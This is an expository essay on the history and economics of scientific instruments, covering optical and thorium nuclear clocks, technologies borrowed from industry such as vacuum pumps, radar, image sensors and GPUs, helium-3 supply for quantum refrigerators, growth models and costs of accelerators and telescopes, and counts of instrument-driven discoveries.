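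The remedy is to define the second by an optical transition, but there is still no consensus on whether to use one kind of atom or several, according to a draft resolution in *Projets de résolution* (2026) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The draft also reports noticeable inconsistencies between some optical clocks, and asks for a proposal by 2030. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (Senaviratne, 2026) lists requirements for the redefinition, including that independent measurements of the ratio between two optical frequencies agree to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Xinhua (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, reported that governments discussed the redefinition at a meeting in Versailles in October 2026, where they also voted to abolish leap seconds from May 2027.

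### The thorium clock

All these clocks use transitions of an atom's electrons. A nucleus is less sensitive to its surroundings, but nuclear transitions usually take far more energy than a laser photon has. Thorium-229 is the only known exception. Two large contributions to the energy of its transition almost cancel, leaving 8.4 electronvolts, which corresponds to ultraviolet light of 148 nanometres.

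Physicists needed to know the energy of the thorium-229 nuclear transition before they could build a laser to excite it. *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues, 2026) traces the search back to 1976, when researchers knew only that the energy was below 100 electronvolts. Later estimates were 3.5, then 7.8 and, in 2022, 8.338 ± 0.024 electronvolts. Pulsed lasers excited the nucleus in 2024. *A continuous-wave vacuum ultraviolet laser for the nuclear clock* (2025) introduced the first continuous laser at the right wavelength. Groups in Vienna and Beijing had working clocks in 2026.

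The design of the Beijing laser depends on spectroscopy of cadmium. Huang, Yan and colleagues combined two 375-nanometre photons and one 710-nanometre photon in hot cadmium vapour to make one 148-nanometre photon (*A nuclear clock synchronized to 229Th*, 2026). They chose 375 nanometres because two such photons match a transition in cadmium, which makes the conversion stronger. The laser was used to measure thorium, and the thorium transition now corrects the laser's frequency.

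This loop is more direct than those in most other instruments, because a laser is both the tool that measures a transition and the part that the measurement improves. Nobody can cool an atom or lock a laser to it without knowing its transitions. But the atoms only correct a laser's slow drift. Its steadiness from one second to the next comes from a pair of mirrors a fixed distance apart. Huang and colleagues used mirrors on a block of very cold silicon. Many of the lasers also come from industry. The lutetium clock needs only commercial laser technology, according to *迄今最精确时钟研制成功* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

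Nuclear clocks still perform far worse than the best atomic clocks. Averaging for τ seconds reduces the random error to 3 × 10⁻¹²/√τ in Vienna and 5 × 10⁻¹³/√τ in Beijing. After 30,000 seconds, the Beijing clock's error is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, some 3,000 times the strontium clock's 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ uncertainty. The Vienna group has already used its clock to look for dark matter, which some theories predict would make the thorium frequency oscillate. The group found no oscillation in 23 hours of data.

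The crystals that hold the thorium are now a serious weakness. In Vienna, the frequency changed by up to 1.7 kilohertz when the laser passed through a different part of the crystal, probably because of strain. The frequencies in the Beijing group's two crystals differed by about 0.6 kilohertz. The group had only 1.4 micrograms of thorium-229 for the better crystal, so it had almost no chance to practise growing it.

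## Improvements that came from outside industries

The most accurate clocks now use commercial lasers, and other instruments have benefited at least as much from customers who had no interest in science. Lamp makers, armies, camera companies and video-game players paid for parts that scientists then adopted.

### Lamps and motor-driven pumps

Air burns up the hot filament of an electric lamp, so lamp makers had to pump out every bulb. Edison's factory system of the late 1870s consisted of scientists' equipment, with two of Sprengel's mercury pumps, one of Geissler's and a McLeod gauge. It reached about 10⁻³ Torr, and workers had to run it by hand, which Redhead calls slow and clumsy.

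Lamp factories needed faster pumping more than a better vacuum. By 1892 Fleuss had made a pump that a motor could drive, with an oil-sealed piston and mechanical valves. It reached 2 × 10⁻⁴ Torr and replaced hand-operated mercury pumps in much of the lamp industry. Gaede's rotating mercury pump of 1905 reached the 10⁻⁶ Torr range, and makers of lamps and radio tubes bought it in large numbers.

The new pumps saved physicists time but did not give them lower pressures. Georg Kahlbaum had already reached 3 × 10⁻⁶ Torr with a Sprengel pump in 1894. The new pumps also used nothing that physicists had learned from gas discharges, so this improvement came from outside their research.

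### Radar

Before and during the Second World War, armed forces wanted to find aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. A short wavelength gives a narrow beam from a small aerial, but pre-war tubes produced little power at wavelengths of about 10 centimetres. The cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot built at Birmingham in 1940, produced enough power at these wavelengths.

Radio astronomy had barely begun. Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories had detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s while looking for sources of static on telephone links. Grote Reber, a radio engineer, then built a 9-metre dish in his garden, which could not separate sources less than about 12 degrees apart. In 1942 James Hey, who was investigating what looked like German jamming of British radar, found that the sun was responsible.

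After the war, radar engineers turned their equipment on the sky. Lindsay McCready, Joseph Pawsey and Ruby Payne-Scott used an air-defence aerial on a cliff in Sydney. Waves from the rising sun reached it directly and also by reflection from the sea, and the two sets alternately reinforced and cancelled each other. The angle between one peak and the next is

λ/(2h),

where h is the height of the cliff. For a wavelength of 1.5 metres and a cliff of about 80 metres this is half a degree, the apparent width of the sun. In early 1946 the group showed that strong bursts came from an area much smaller than the sun's disc, near a large group of sunspots.

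Accelerator builders adopted tubes used in wartime radar. William Hansen's first electron accelerator at Stanford, in 1947, ran on a radar magnetron and reached 6 MeV. Longer machines need many tubes working exactly in step. Klystrons suit this better because they amplify a common signal, whereas each magnetron generates its own. The best wartime klystrons gave pulses of about 30 kilowatts. Edward Ginzton and Marvin Chodorow at Stanford set out to build one a thousand times more powerful, and within a few years their tubes were delivering well over ten megawatts. Manufacturers later used such klystrons in radar sets and in hospital machines that treat cancer.

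Townes's ammonia experiments, which led to the maser, relied on radar equipment. The equipment worked at a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, which water vapour in the air absorbs, so the armed forces had little use for it.

### Digital image sensors

A photographic plate records only one or two per cent of the light that reaches it. In 1969 Willard Boyle and George Smith at Bell Laboratories thought of the *charge-coupled device*, or CCD, while looking for a new kind of computer memory. Light frees electrons in a silicon chip, and electrodes collect them in rows of tiny wells. Changing voltages then move the charge from well to well to an amplifier, which measures it. Electronics companies wanted the chip for video cameras, and US intelligence agencies wanted satellites that could send pictures by radio instead of dropping film.

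A good CCD records more than 80 per cent of the light that reaches it. An astronomer who replaced a plate that recorded 2 per cent with a chip that recorded 80 per cent gained a factor of 40, equivalent to making the telescope's mirror 6.3 (√40) times as wide. No telescope builder could have matched that at a similar price. But the chips were small (an early one from the 1970s had 400 by 400 pixels), so astronomers who surveyed large areas of sky kept using plates into the 1990s. The chips also needed cooling, and scientists worked with manufacturers to make them thinner and less noisy.

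In the 1990s, Eric Fossum's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted smaller cameras for spacecraft. They put an amplifier in every pixel of the image sensor and made the sensor with CMOS, the ordinary manufacturing process for computer chips. Phone makers later bought billions of these sensors. The direct electron detectors that transformed cryo-electron microscopy are also CMOS chips.

### Video games and scientific computing

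A game that redraws a two-million-pixel screen 60 times a second must calculate 120 million colours a second. The calculations are short and nearly the same for each pixel, so a *graphics processor* does thousands of them at once. Many scientific problems have the same form, such as calculating the forces on a million atoms.

In the early 2000s manufacturers of graphics processors began to let programmers write their own pixel calculations, and scientists used the chips by rewriting their problems as image processing. *Lattice QCD as a video game*, a 2006 particle physics paper, did this for calculations about quarks. In 2007 Nvidia, a maker of graphics processors, released software that made such rewriting unnecessary. In 2012 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee added graphics processors to its main supercomputer, which became about ten times faster while using only a little more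 electricity. Four years later a new version of RELION, a program that aligns and averages cryo-EM images, used graphics processors to run its slowest steps more than ten times faster.

### Who invents instruments

Scientists build instruments as well as buy parts for them. In 1976 the economist Eric von Hippel published a study of 111 innovations in gas chromatographs, nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, ultraviolet spectrophotometers and transmission electron microscopes. He used publications and interviews to find out who had built and used the first working version of each innovation.

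| Type of innovation | Number in the study | First built by users |
|---|---|---|
| Original instrument | 4 | 100 per cent |
| Major improvement | 44 | 82 per cent |
| Minor improvement | 63 | 70 per cent of those he could trace |

The manufacturers usually contributed by making a user's prototype more reliable and easier to produce. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by users* notes that von Hippel later found a similar pattern in semiconductor manufacturing equipment. A 1994 study by William Riggs and von Hippel found that, for instruments that analyse surfaces, users tended to make the scientifically important improvements and manufacturers the commercially important ones.

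These figures do not measure how common instrument loops are. Von Hippel counted only innovations that a company eventually sold, and he asked who built the prototype, not where its ideas and parts came from. A chemist who improved a spectrometer with an amplifier designed for radios would count as a user-inventor, even though the improvement came largely from outside. The study does show that someone who knows the instrument's limits usually has to fit the outside part to it.

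Instruments developed for science have also spread to industry. In 1992, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that new instruments are among the main economic products of university research, and that economists had overlooked them. For example, chip makers use small accelerators to shoot atoms into silicon and electron microscopes to inspect the result. Nuclear magnetic resonance began as a way to measure the magnetism of nuclei, became a standard tool of chemistry and was then used in hospital MRI scanners, which created a large market for superconducting wire.

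### Quantum computers and scarce helium-3

Demand from quantum computing is now improving refrigerators, roughly as demand for lamps improved pumps. Many quantum computers use superconducting circuits that operate at about 0.01 kelvin, so their builders buy dilution refrigerators, which use helium-3. In 2025 the refrigerator maker Maybell Quantum agreed to buy thousands of litres of the gas from Interlune, with deliveries every year from 2029 to 2035 (The Quantum Insider, *Maybell Quantum Secures Helium-3 Supply from Interlune for Scalable Cryogenics*, 2025). Interlune hopes eventually to mine helium-3 on the Moon.

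Helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, which has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a kilogram of tritium yields about 420 litres of the gas in its first year and less each year after. World production was about 40,000 litres in both 2024 and 2025, according to Goodin (2026) in *Helium and Rare Gases*. A mid-size refrigerator holds and recirculates about 40 litres, according to PostQuantum's *Helium-3 Alternatives*. A year's production could therefore fill about a thousand refrigerators, but some of it is Russian and closed to Western buyers, and other users compete for the rest.

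Low-temperature laboratories have faced a helium-3 shortage before. After 2001 the United States installed hundreds of helium-3 detectors to catch smuggled nuclear material, and in 2008 the country used about 79,000 litres of the gas (PostQuantum). The price had been under $100 a litre, but the head of the Dutch company Leiden Cryogenics soon paid $2,150 a litre, according to Physics Today's *DOE begins rationing helium-3*. Physics Today's *US government agencies work to minimize damage due to helium-3 shortfall* describes how one supplier offered to buy back gas from obsolete instruments, but customers who heard about the shortage refused to sell.

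Helium-3 prices in 2026 vary widely. PostQuantum puts purified gas above $10,000 a litre, with bulk and subsidised gas cheaper. WireByte's *Helium-3 Shortage Looms* (2026) gives a price of about $2,000 a litre at Lancaster University. At these prices, filling a 40-litre refrigerator would cost from $80,000 to over $400,000, compared with less than $4,000 before the first shortage.

It is hard to say how much of the price increase is due to quantum computing. Border detectors caused the first twentyfold rise, and Western buyers lost their Russian supply in 2022. Estimates of the present shortage also conflict. PostQuantum estimates a gap of 20,000 to 40,000 litres a year, although it also considers many demand forecasts inflated. The DOE Isotope Program's *Supply and Demand of Helium-3 (He-3)* describes the earlier shortage as mitigated and puts demand below 6,000 litres, but this covers only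 the US government's needs. The programme may not know the wider market well, since GAO's *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2026), a US government audit, found that the programme does not systematically assess demand for the isotopes it sells. The programme charges American researchers reduced prices, so the increase probably affects laboratories elsewhere more.

Detector makers escaped the first shortage by switching to boron and lithium. Refrigerator makers cannot do the same, because no other substance can replace helium-3 in the mixing chamber. They need a different machine, a warmer computer or more gas:

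- **Magnetic cooling** needs no helium-3. The German company kiutra has run a magnetic refrigerator continuously below 0.03 kelvin, but it removes only about 3 microwatts at 0.05 kelvin. A large dilution refrigerator removes more than 30 microwatts at 0.02 kelvin. A new kiutra model, due to reach customers in 2027, should manage 20. Chinese researchers have also developed an alloy for this kind of cooling (New Atlas' *New supercool alloy could take the heat off helium-3*).
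- **Silicon quantum processors** can work above 1 kelvin, where ordinary helium is enough. Their operations on pairs of quantum bits succeeded 98.92 per cent of the time in a 2024 experiment. PostQuantum thinks they need at least 99.5 per cent to be practical.
- **Ordinary helium** from natural gas contains up to 0.3 parts per million of helium-3. Superfluid helium-4 flows through pores that hold helium-3 back. Getting 1,000 litres a year would mean processing some 10 million cubic metres, about 5 per cent of world helium production. Interlune has produced helium-3 of 99 per cent purity from ordinary helium, as Darth Sahara (2026), in *Редчайший гелий-3 научились извлекать из обычного гелия*, reports.

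The last method would close an indirect loop, because physicists discovered superfluidity using refrigerators and could now use it to supply colder ones. But ordinary helium is scarce too. The war with Iran has cut off about 30 per cent of the supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The gas company Messer raised its prices by about 14 per cent early in the war, although many laboratories said they were not yet having difficulty (Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin*). Scientists get no priority when supplies run out (Physics World's *Qatar blockade highlights fragility of helium supply*).

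### When the market moves on

Demand from outside industries can keep an instrument improving after the science around it has stalled. During the three decades when vacuum readings were stuck near 10⁻⁸ Torr, engineers kept improving the pumps that industry continued to buy. In 1928, for example, Burch replaced the mercury in vapour pumps with oil.

Scientists who depend on an outside industry for a technology can also lose access to it when that industry moves on. Radio-tube makers dropped Gaede's fast-spinning molecular pump when the vapour pump arrived. Few people used the molecular pump again until the 1970s, by which time engineers could build fast rotors with very narrow gaps. In 2015 Sony told customers that it would stop making CCD sensors because most camera makers had moved to CMOS. Astronomers who still prefer CCDs now depend on a few specialist suppliers.

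Graphics processors may be getting less suited to some scientific work as chipmakers design them for AI. Many physics simulations need numbers stored in 64 bits, while AI systems work well with far fewer bits. Nvidia's B200 chip does about 37 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Its B300, which followed in 2025 and uses more of its area for AI, does little more than one trillion. Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by combining low-precision operations.

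Quantum computing companies could similarly stop using dilution refrigerators. If processors that work at 1 kelvin become the standard, other laboratories may get cheaper helium-3, but fewer companies will pay to improve the coldest refrigerators.

### How far back to trace a link

These industries grew partly out of earlier instruments. Edison took his vacuum methods from Crookes, and radar tubes descend from the tubes physicists used to study cathode rays. Improvements that came from outside industries may therefore also be cases of instruments improving through the science they made possible, only over a longer time.

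Some parts can reasonably be credited to earlier science and instruments. Nobody could have designed a klystron without knowing about electrons, or discovered cathode rays without a good pump. But the same reasoning would credit Guericke's pump for the graphics processor, by way of the electron and the transistor, which takes it too far. Knowledge of electrons made the klystron possible, but every electronics company had that knowledge by the 1930s, so it cannot explain why klystrons became a thousand times more powerful just after the war, or why graphics processors improved so fast after 2000. The money and the customers explain much more of both improvements.

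It is sensible to stop tracing an improvement back to a finding once that finding had become common knowledge among instrument makers. Makers whose instruments did not improve had equal access to it by then, so it cannot explain the difference. The hot-cathode gauge passes this test fairly well. Buckley described it within 20 years of Thomson's work on the electron and ten years after de Forest's triode, when pumps had just begun to reach pressures too low for the older gauges to measure.

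## How fast instruments improved and what it cost

Better instruments can help people build still better ones. Whether improvement keeps speeding up depends on how much each gain helps with the next.

### When feedback speeds up growth

Let P be an instrument's performance, such as the energy of an accelerator, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dP/dt = cP^φ,

where c is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) describes the feedback. If φ is 0, performance has no effect on the rate, so there is no feedback. If φ is above 0, better instruments improve faster in absolute terms. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. For an instrument that starts by improving at 10 per cent a year, the model gives these times:

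| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

With φ = 0.5, an instrument that has become four times as good improves twice as fast. But its next doubling is four times as large, so it takes twice as long. Growth therefore slows in percentage terms despite the feedback. Exponential growth requires φ = 1. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if φ is above 1. With φ = 1.5, the formula gives infinite performance after 20 years, so some limit must take effect before then.

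### Five long records

The table compares five kinds of progress. The last is the cost of *sequencing* a human genome, or reading the order of the chemical units in a person's DNA. A doubling takes about 30% as long as a tenfold gain.

| Measure | Period | Change | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy | 1930–1988 | 10⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁵ eV | 6 |
| | 1988–2015 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 9 × 10¹⁶ eV | 16 |
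| Telescope diameter | 1609–1948 | 3.7 cm to 5.08 m | 160 |
| | 1948–1993 | 5.08 to 10 m | 150 |
| | 1993–2029 (planned) | 10 to 39.5 m | 60 |
| Clock uncertainty | 1955–1999 | 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 |
| | 1999–2015 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 |
| | 2015–2026 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 |
| Lowest measured pressure | 1659–1851 | 6 to 0.5 Torr | 180 |
| | 1851–1918 | 0.5 to 2 × 10⁻⁸ Torr | 9 |
| | 1918–1950 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ Torr | 12 |
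| | 1950–2026 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 10⁻¹⁴ Torr | 20 |
| Cost of a human genome | 2001–2016 | $95 million to $1,500 | 3 |
| | 2016–2022 | $1,500 to $525 | 13 |

Physicists call the record of accelerator energies over time the *Livingston curve*, after Lawrence's colleague Stanley Livingston. For a collider, it often shows the beam energy that a machine with a stationary target would need to produce the same collisions. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, found that energy grew about 33-fold a decade over six decades, and they expected the LHC to continue the trend by 2005. The LHC reached 13 TeV in 2015. Under CERN's present plan, the next proton collider would start in the mid-2070s at 85 TeV or more (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*, 2025). At 85 TeV, the equivalent stationary-target energy would have grown about 40-fold in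 60 years, compared with more than a billionfold at the old rate. Growth was steady until about 1990 and has slowed sharply since.

Telescopes have grown at a roughly steady rate over the centuries, but with long pauses between increases. *The Era of Extremely Large Optical Telescopes* (2026) starts with Galileo's 37-millimetre lens and notes that the Hale Telescope in California was the largest effective telescope for 45 years after 1948. If Europe's Extremely Large Telescope opens on schedule in 2029, growth since 1993 will have been much faster than before.

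Clocks improved steadily, with a burst after 2000. *Optical atomic clocks* (Poli, Oates and colleagues, 2014) reports that caesium clocks improved about tenfold every decade, and that optical clocks then improved a thousandfold in little more than one decade. *Search for New Physics with Atoms and Molecules* (2017) gives the best uncertainty in 2015 as 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. By April 2025 the record was 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, held by the aluminium clock in *High-Stability Single-Ion Clock with 5.5×10^-19 Systematic Uncertainty* (2025). At that pace a tenfold gain would take 18 years, so progress seemed to be slowing. The lutetium clocks then restored the old rate, judging by their estimated uncertainty.

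The rate of improvement increased more for the lowest measured pressure than for any other record. A tenfold reduction took about 180 years before 1851 and nine years afterwards. New demand from physicists studying electrical discharges explains this change better than feedback does. The lowest reading then stopped falling for three decades because of a fault in the gauges, and progress since 1950 has been slower.

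The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001. From these figures, DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* puts the cost per human genome at $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, and ITIF (2018) puts it at $1,500 in 2016. The cost fell most sharply in 2008, when machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once replaced an older method. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes this as ten years' progress in one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which gives a tenfold gain in under seven years. Sequencing improved much faster than that until 2016 and more slowly afterwards. The manufacturer Illumina reached $200 per genome in 2023, but that figure may not cover the same expenses as NHGRI's.

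None of the five records kept speeding up for long.

### New technologies keep the curves rising

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1960s that science normally grows exponentially and that such growth must eventually reach a ceiling. Refining an existing technology eventually stops producing worthwhile gains. According to *Big and Small* (Ekers 2010), Price saw three possible outcomes at the ceiling: progress becomes erratic, the field dies out, or a new technology or way of organising the work starts another period of growth.

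On the accelerator curve, each technology rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Technology | Beam energy where it levelled off |
|---|---|
| Single high voltage | a few MeV |
| Cyclotron | about 20 MeV |
| Synchrotron with weak focusing | about 10 GeV |
| Synchrotron with strong focusing and a stationary target | about 1 TeV |
| Colliding beams | equivalent to 100,000 TeV so far |

The smooth Livingston curve runs along the tops of these shorter curves. In 1954 Enrico Fermi extrapolated it to an accelerator encircling the Earth, which would have fired particles at stationary targets and produced collisions of about 3 TeV. According to *The International Linear Collider* (2007), he predicted that it could be built in 1994 for $170 billion. The LHC has passed that energy in a 27-kilometre tunnel for a small fraction of that price, because colliding beams had replaced stationary targets. But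 most of the ideas behind the curve did not use particles discovered with accelerators, so its steady rise is not evidence of a strong loop.

Telescopes show the same pattern. *A Thousand Earths* (2019) describes periods of growth that ended when lenses, and later single mirrors, became too heavy to enlarge. In radio astronomy, arrays of smaller dishes took over from huge single dishes in the 1980s. Ekers reports that the sensitivity of radio telescopes has risen 100,000-fold since 1940, doubling every three years. At that rate the rise would take about 50 years, so the two figures agree only if it ended around 1990. Curves like this can also influence which instruments get built. In 1990, according to *The History of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA)* (2012), Ekers used Price's argument to make the case for continued growth.

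Ekers also says, as a simplification, that fields which stopped growing exponentially have died out. People who study only active fields will therefore find exponential growth almost everywhere.

### Money, staff and building time

Palmer and Gallardo tried to separate the effects of money and ideas. The cost of a leading accelerator rose from a few thousand dollars in 1930 to a few billion for the LHC, a factor of about a million. Energy rose by a factor of 10¹², so they credited the other factor of a million to new ideas. That split depends on how one counts energy. The energy available in a collision rose from about 50,000 eV to 14 trillion eV, roughly 300 million times, which leaves a factor of only about 300 for ideas.

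*Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (Zimmermann, 2018) gives a similar figure for a shorter period. The cost per GeV of collision energy fell from about 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 to 0.3 million for the LHC, at 2008 prices. Part of this 200-fold fall came from the LHC's reuse of an existing tunnel and older accelerators.

Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a formula to the costs of 17 large machines, some built and some only planned. For a machine with superconducting magnets, the total in billions of dollars is about

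2√(L/10) + 2√E + 2√(P/100),

where L is the length of tunnel in kilometres, E the energy in TeV and P the electric power in megawatts. The formula is accurate to about 30 per cent. A 100 TeV proton collider with 100 kilometres of tunnel and 400 megawatts would cost 6.3 + 20 + 4, or about $30 billion. Shiltsev thought that the world's particle physicists could afford about $10 billion.

CERN therefore plans to build the cheaper electron–positron collider before the proton machine. *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) puts the collider's cost at 15.3 billion francs, including four experiments but not staff. Arduini and colleagues estimate that building it or either of its main rivals would take 10,000 to 15,000 person-years. Shiltsev estimated that only 4,000 to 4,500 people in the world worked on accelerators in 2014, so the job would have occupied all of them for two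 to four years.

Building times have grown too. Lawrence's cyclotrons went from 80,000 eV in January 1931 to 1.22 MeV a year later. The LHC took 15 years from approval to first operation, and CERN shed about 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost, according to Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*. The LHC's successor needs more money than CERN's current budget provides and would not start operating before the second half of the 2040s. Long building times slow any instrument that improves through its own findings, because a finding cannot improve performance until somebody finishes the next machine.

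Until the 1980s, a telescope's cost grew roughly as its diameter to the power 2.6, according to *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025). Doubling the diameter therefore gave four times the light at about six times the cost. At that rate, nobody could have afforded the 8- and 10-metre telescopes of the 1990s. The paper argues that new technology makes a telescope of a given size cheaper but does not change the exponent.

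Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie (2026), in *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy*, found that the power did change, from about 2.5 for single mirrors to 2.0 for mirrors made of many segments. The cost per unit of light collected therefore no longer rises with size. The 39-metre Extremely Large Telescope should collect nearly 16 times as much light as one of the 10-metre Keck telescopes in Hawaii for about six times the cost. But the result is based on seven telescopes, three of them unfinished, and one planned 30-metre telescope would cost nearly twice as much as the Extremely Large Telescope. For work that does not need sharp images, they calculate that an array of small, mass-produced telescopes can be ten times cheaper.

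Reorganisation can also overcome a limit on funding. Ekers describes how astronomers moved from individual projects to institutes, then to national and finally international observatories, each of which could pay for what the previous kind could not. This approach can't extend beyond international projects, because there is no larger group to fund them.

### Discoveries get harder to make

Finding new things may also take more effort as a field matures. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2011) measured ease by size, assuming that people find big asteroids and mammals first. The average diameter of newly discovered asteroids fell by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1802 and 2008, which halves it every 28 years. The average weight of newly described mammals fell at almost the same rate. For chemical elements, where heavier ones are usually rarer or less stable, ease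 fell by about 0.7 per cent a year.

Arbesman treats the number of discoveries per year as effort multiplied by ease. If ease falls by 2.5 per cent a year, effort must grow by about 2.5 per cent a year to keep the rate of discovery constant. Biologists have described new mammals at a fairly constant rate of about 250 species a decade, although total scientific output has grown enormously.

The evidence is strongest for asteroids, where an exponential curve explains 93 per cent of the variation, compared with only about a third for mammals and elements. Size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A better telescope reveals smaller asteroids, so the average size of those discovered would fall even if each discovery took no more work than before. If improvements to instruments become harder in the same way, φ will be lower.

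### What the curves can hide

Steady growth in an instrument's performance does not show how strong the feedback is. In the growth model, c stands for everything except the instrument's own performance, including money and staff. If c grows by a fraction g each year and φ is below 1, performance eventually grows by about g/(1 − φ) a year. Growth of 10 per cent a year could come from φ = 1 with constant c, from φ = 0.5 with c rising by 5 per cent a year, or from no feedback at all with c rising by 10 per cent a year. If sponsors increased their spending fast enough, the feedback could weaken from φ = 0.5 to nothing with hardly any change in the growth rate.

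Spending has sometimes grown that fast. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* (2016) finds that the cost of leading X-ray observatories in space grew by about 10 per cent a year between 1970 and 1999, while the US economy has long grown by about 2 per cent a year. Such growth in spending can support improvements in instruments for decades, but not indefinitely.

The choice of measure can change the shape of a curve as well as its steepness. Shiltsev and Zimmermann show that collision energy rose tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that a collider's power to make discoveries depends on the logarithm of its energy, so each tenfold rise in energy adds the same amount of that power. By that measure, the exponential Livingston curve becomes a straight line, which means φ = 0 in the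 growth model.

The sharpness of telescopes has a very different history from their diameter. *The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Interim Report* (2018) shows that resolution jumped in the early 1600s from the eye's one arcminute (60 arcseconds) to about one arcsecond, followed by a long gap before the Hubble Space Telescope improved resolution another tenfold. Diameters grew more than a hundredfold during that gap, but the air blurred the images.

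Records of accuracy can also leave out gains in speed. *A multi-ion optical clock with 5 × 10^-19 uncertainty* (Filzinger, 2026) describes a clock that uses up to ten strontium ions at once. Its uncertainty of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ is not a record, but ten ions can reach a given precision in about a tenth of the time one ion needs.

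## How many major discoveries depended on new instruments

Growth curves show how much instruments improved, but not how much the improvement mattered to science. Several researchers have tried to measure that by counting discoveries. Nearly all found that new instruments or methods mattered more than theory, but they disagree about what counts as a discovery or an instrument.

### Discoveries in astronomy

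In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), the astrophysicist Martin Harwit listed 43 cosmic phenomena and asked what had led astronomers to each. Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues summarise his findings in *The Exploration of the Unknown*. A large share of the discoveries followed from observing at new wavelengths or with finer resolution in angle, time or frequency. Theorists had seldom predicted the discoveries, which usually came within five years of a new technology. The technology often came from outside astronomy, particularly the military.

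Harwit also estimated how many major phenomena remained to be found, based on how often astronomers had rediscovered a known one with a completely different kind of instrument. Biologists count fish in a similar way. If they tag 40 fish in a lake, later catch 20 and find tags on 8, they have tagged about 40 per cent of the fish, so the lake holds about 100. Harwit concluded that astronomers had already seen 30 to 40 per cent of the major phenomena. This is probably too high, because conspicuous phenomena are easy to find with any instrument and are therefore more likely to be rediscovered.

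Wilkinson and four other radio astronomers listed 17 key discoveries made in their field between 1933 and the 1990s, with the telescope that made each one and the improvement that allowed it. Theory helped with six, including the radio signal of hydrogen and the first gravitational lens. They count the other 11 as not a direct result of theory. Two of those 11 had been predicted, but the predictions played no part in the discovery. The astronomers chose the list themselves, and they were arguing that the Square Kilometre Array should be designed to find the unexpected.

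Harwit found that a telescope's size had little to do with its success, but astronomers made most radio discoveries with the largest radio telescopes of the time. One reason is that a radio telescope's sensitivity rises in proportion to its collecting area, while an optical telescope's often rises only with the square root of the area. A telescope's purpose was a poor guide to what astronomers would find with it. For example, the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico was built to study the upper atmosphere, but astronomers later used it to find the first planets outside the solar system.

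Sometimes the instrument existed long before the discovery. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) describes how Robert Dicke could have detected the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang in 1946, with a simple receiver he had already built. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it nearly 20 years later, while looking for the source of noise in a communications antenna. In 1968 a US observatory refused to search for water in space with its 43-metre telescope because theorists expected the signal to be too weak. Another group then found a very strong signal with a 6-metre dish.

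Pulsars were discovered with a telescope built to study an effect that an earlier telescope had revealed. In 1962 and 1963 Margaret Clark, a student at Cambridge, noticed that some radio sources flickered every second or two when they were close to the sun in the sky. Most telescopes responded too slowly to show the flicker, but hers was faster. Antony Hewish then designed a larger telescope that responded even faster to study the effect, and Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars with it. Clark's finding gave Hewish a reason to build the telescope, though he could have built it without that reason. Other instruments could also detect pulsars. At around the same time Charles Schisler, a US Air Force officer, independently found ten of them with a missile-warning radar in Alaska.

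### Revolutions and prizes

In a talk excerpted in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* (2022), the physicist Freeman Dyson credited about twenty scientific revolutions of the past 500 years to new tools and seven to new concepts, in contrast to Thomas Kuhn, who emphasized concepts. Dyson named all seven conceptual revolutions: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and quantum mechanics. He named only two driven by tools, Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-rays to find the structure of DNA, and said he would not attempt a complete list. His ratio of nearly three to one is therefore an informed guess, since nobody can check the revolutions he didn't name.

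The psychologist Anthony Greenwald did publish his list. *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012) sorted the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011, counting a prize twice if it rewarded two distinct contributions.

| Field | Method | Theory | Share for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 71 per cent |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 85 per cent |
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | 91 per cent |
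| Total | 63 | 14 | 82 per cent |

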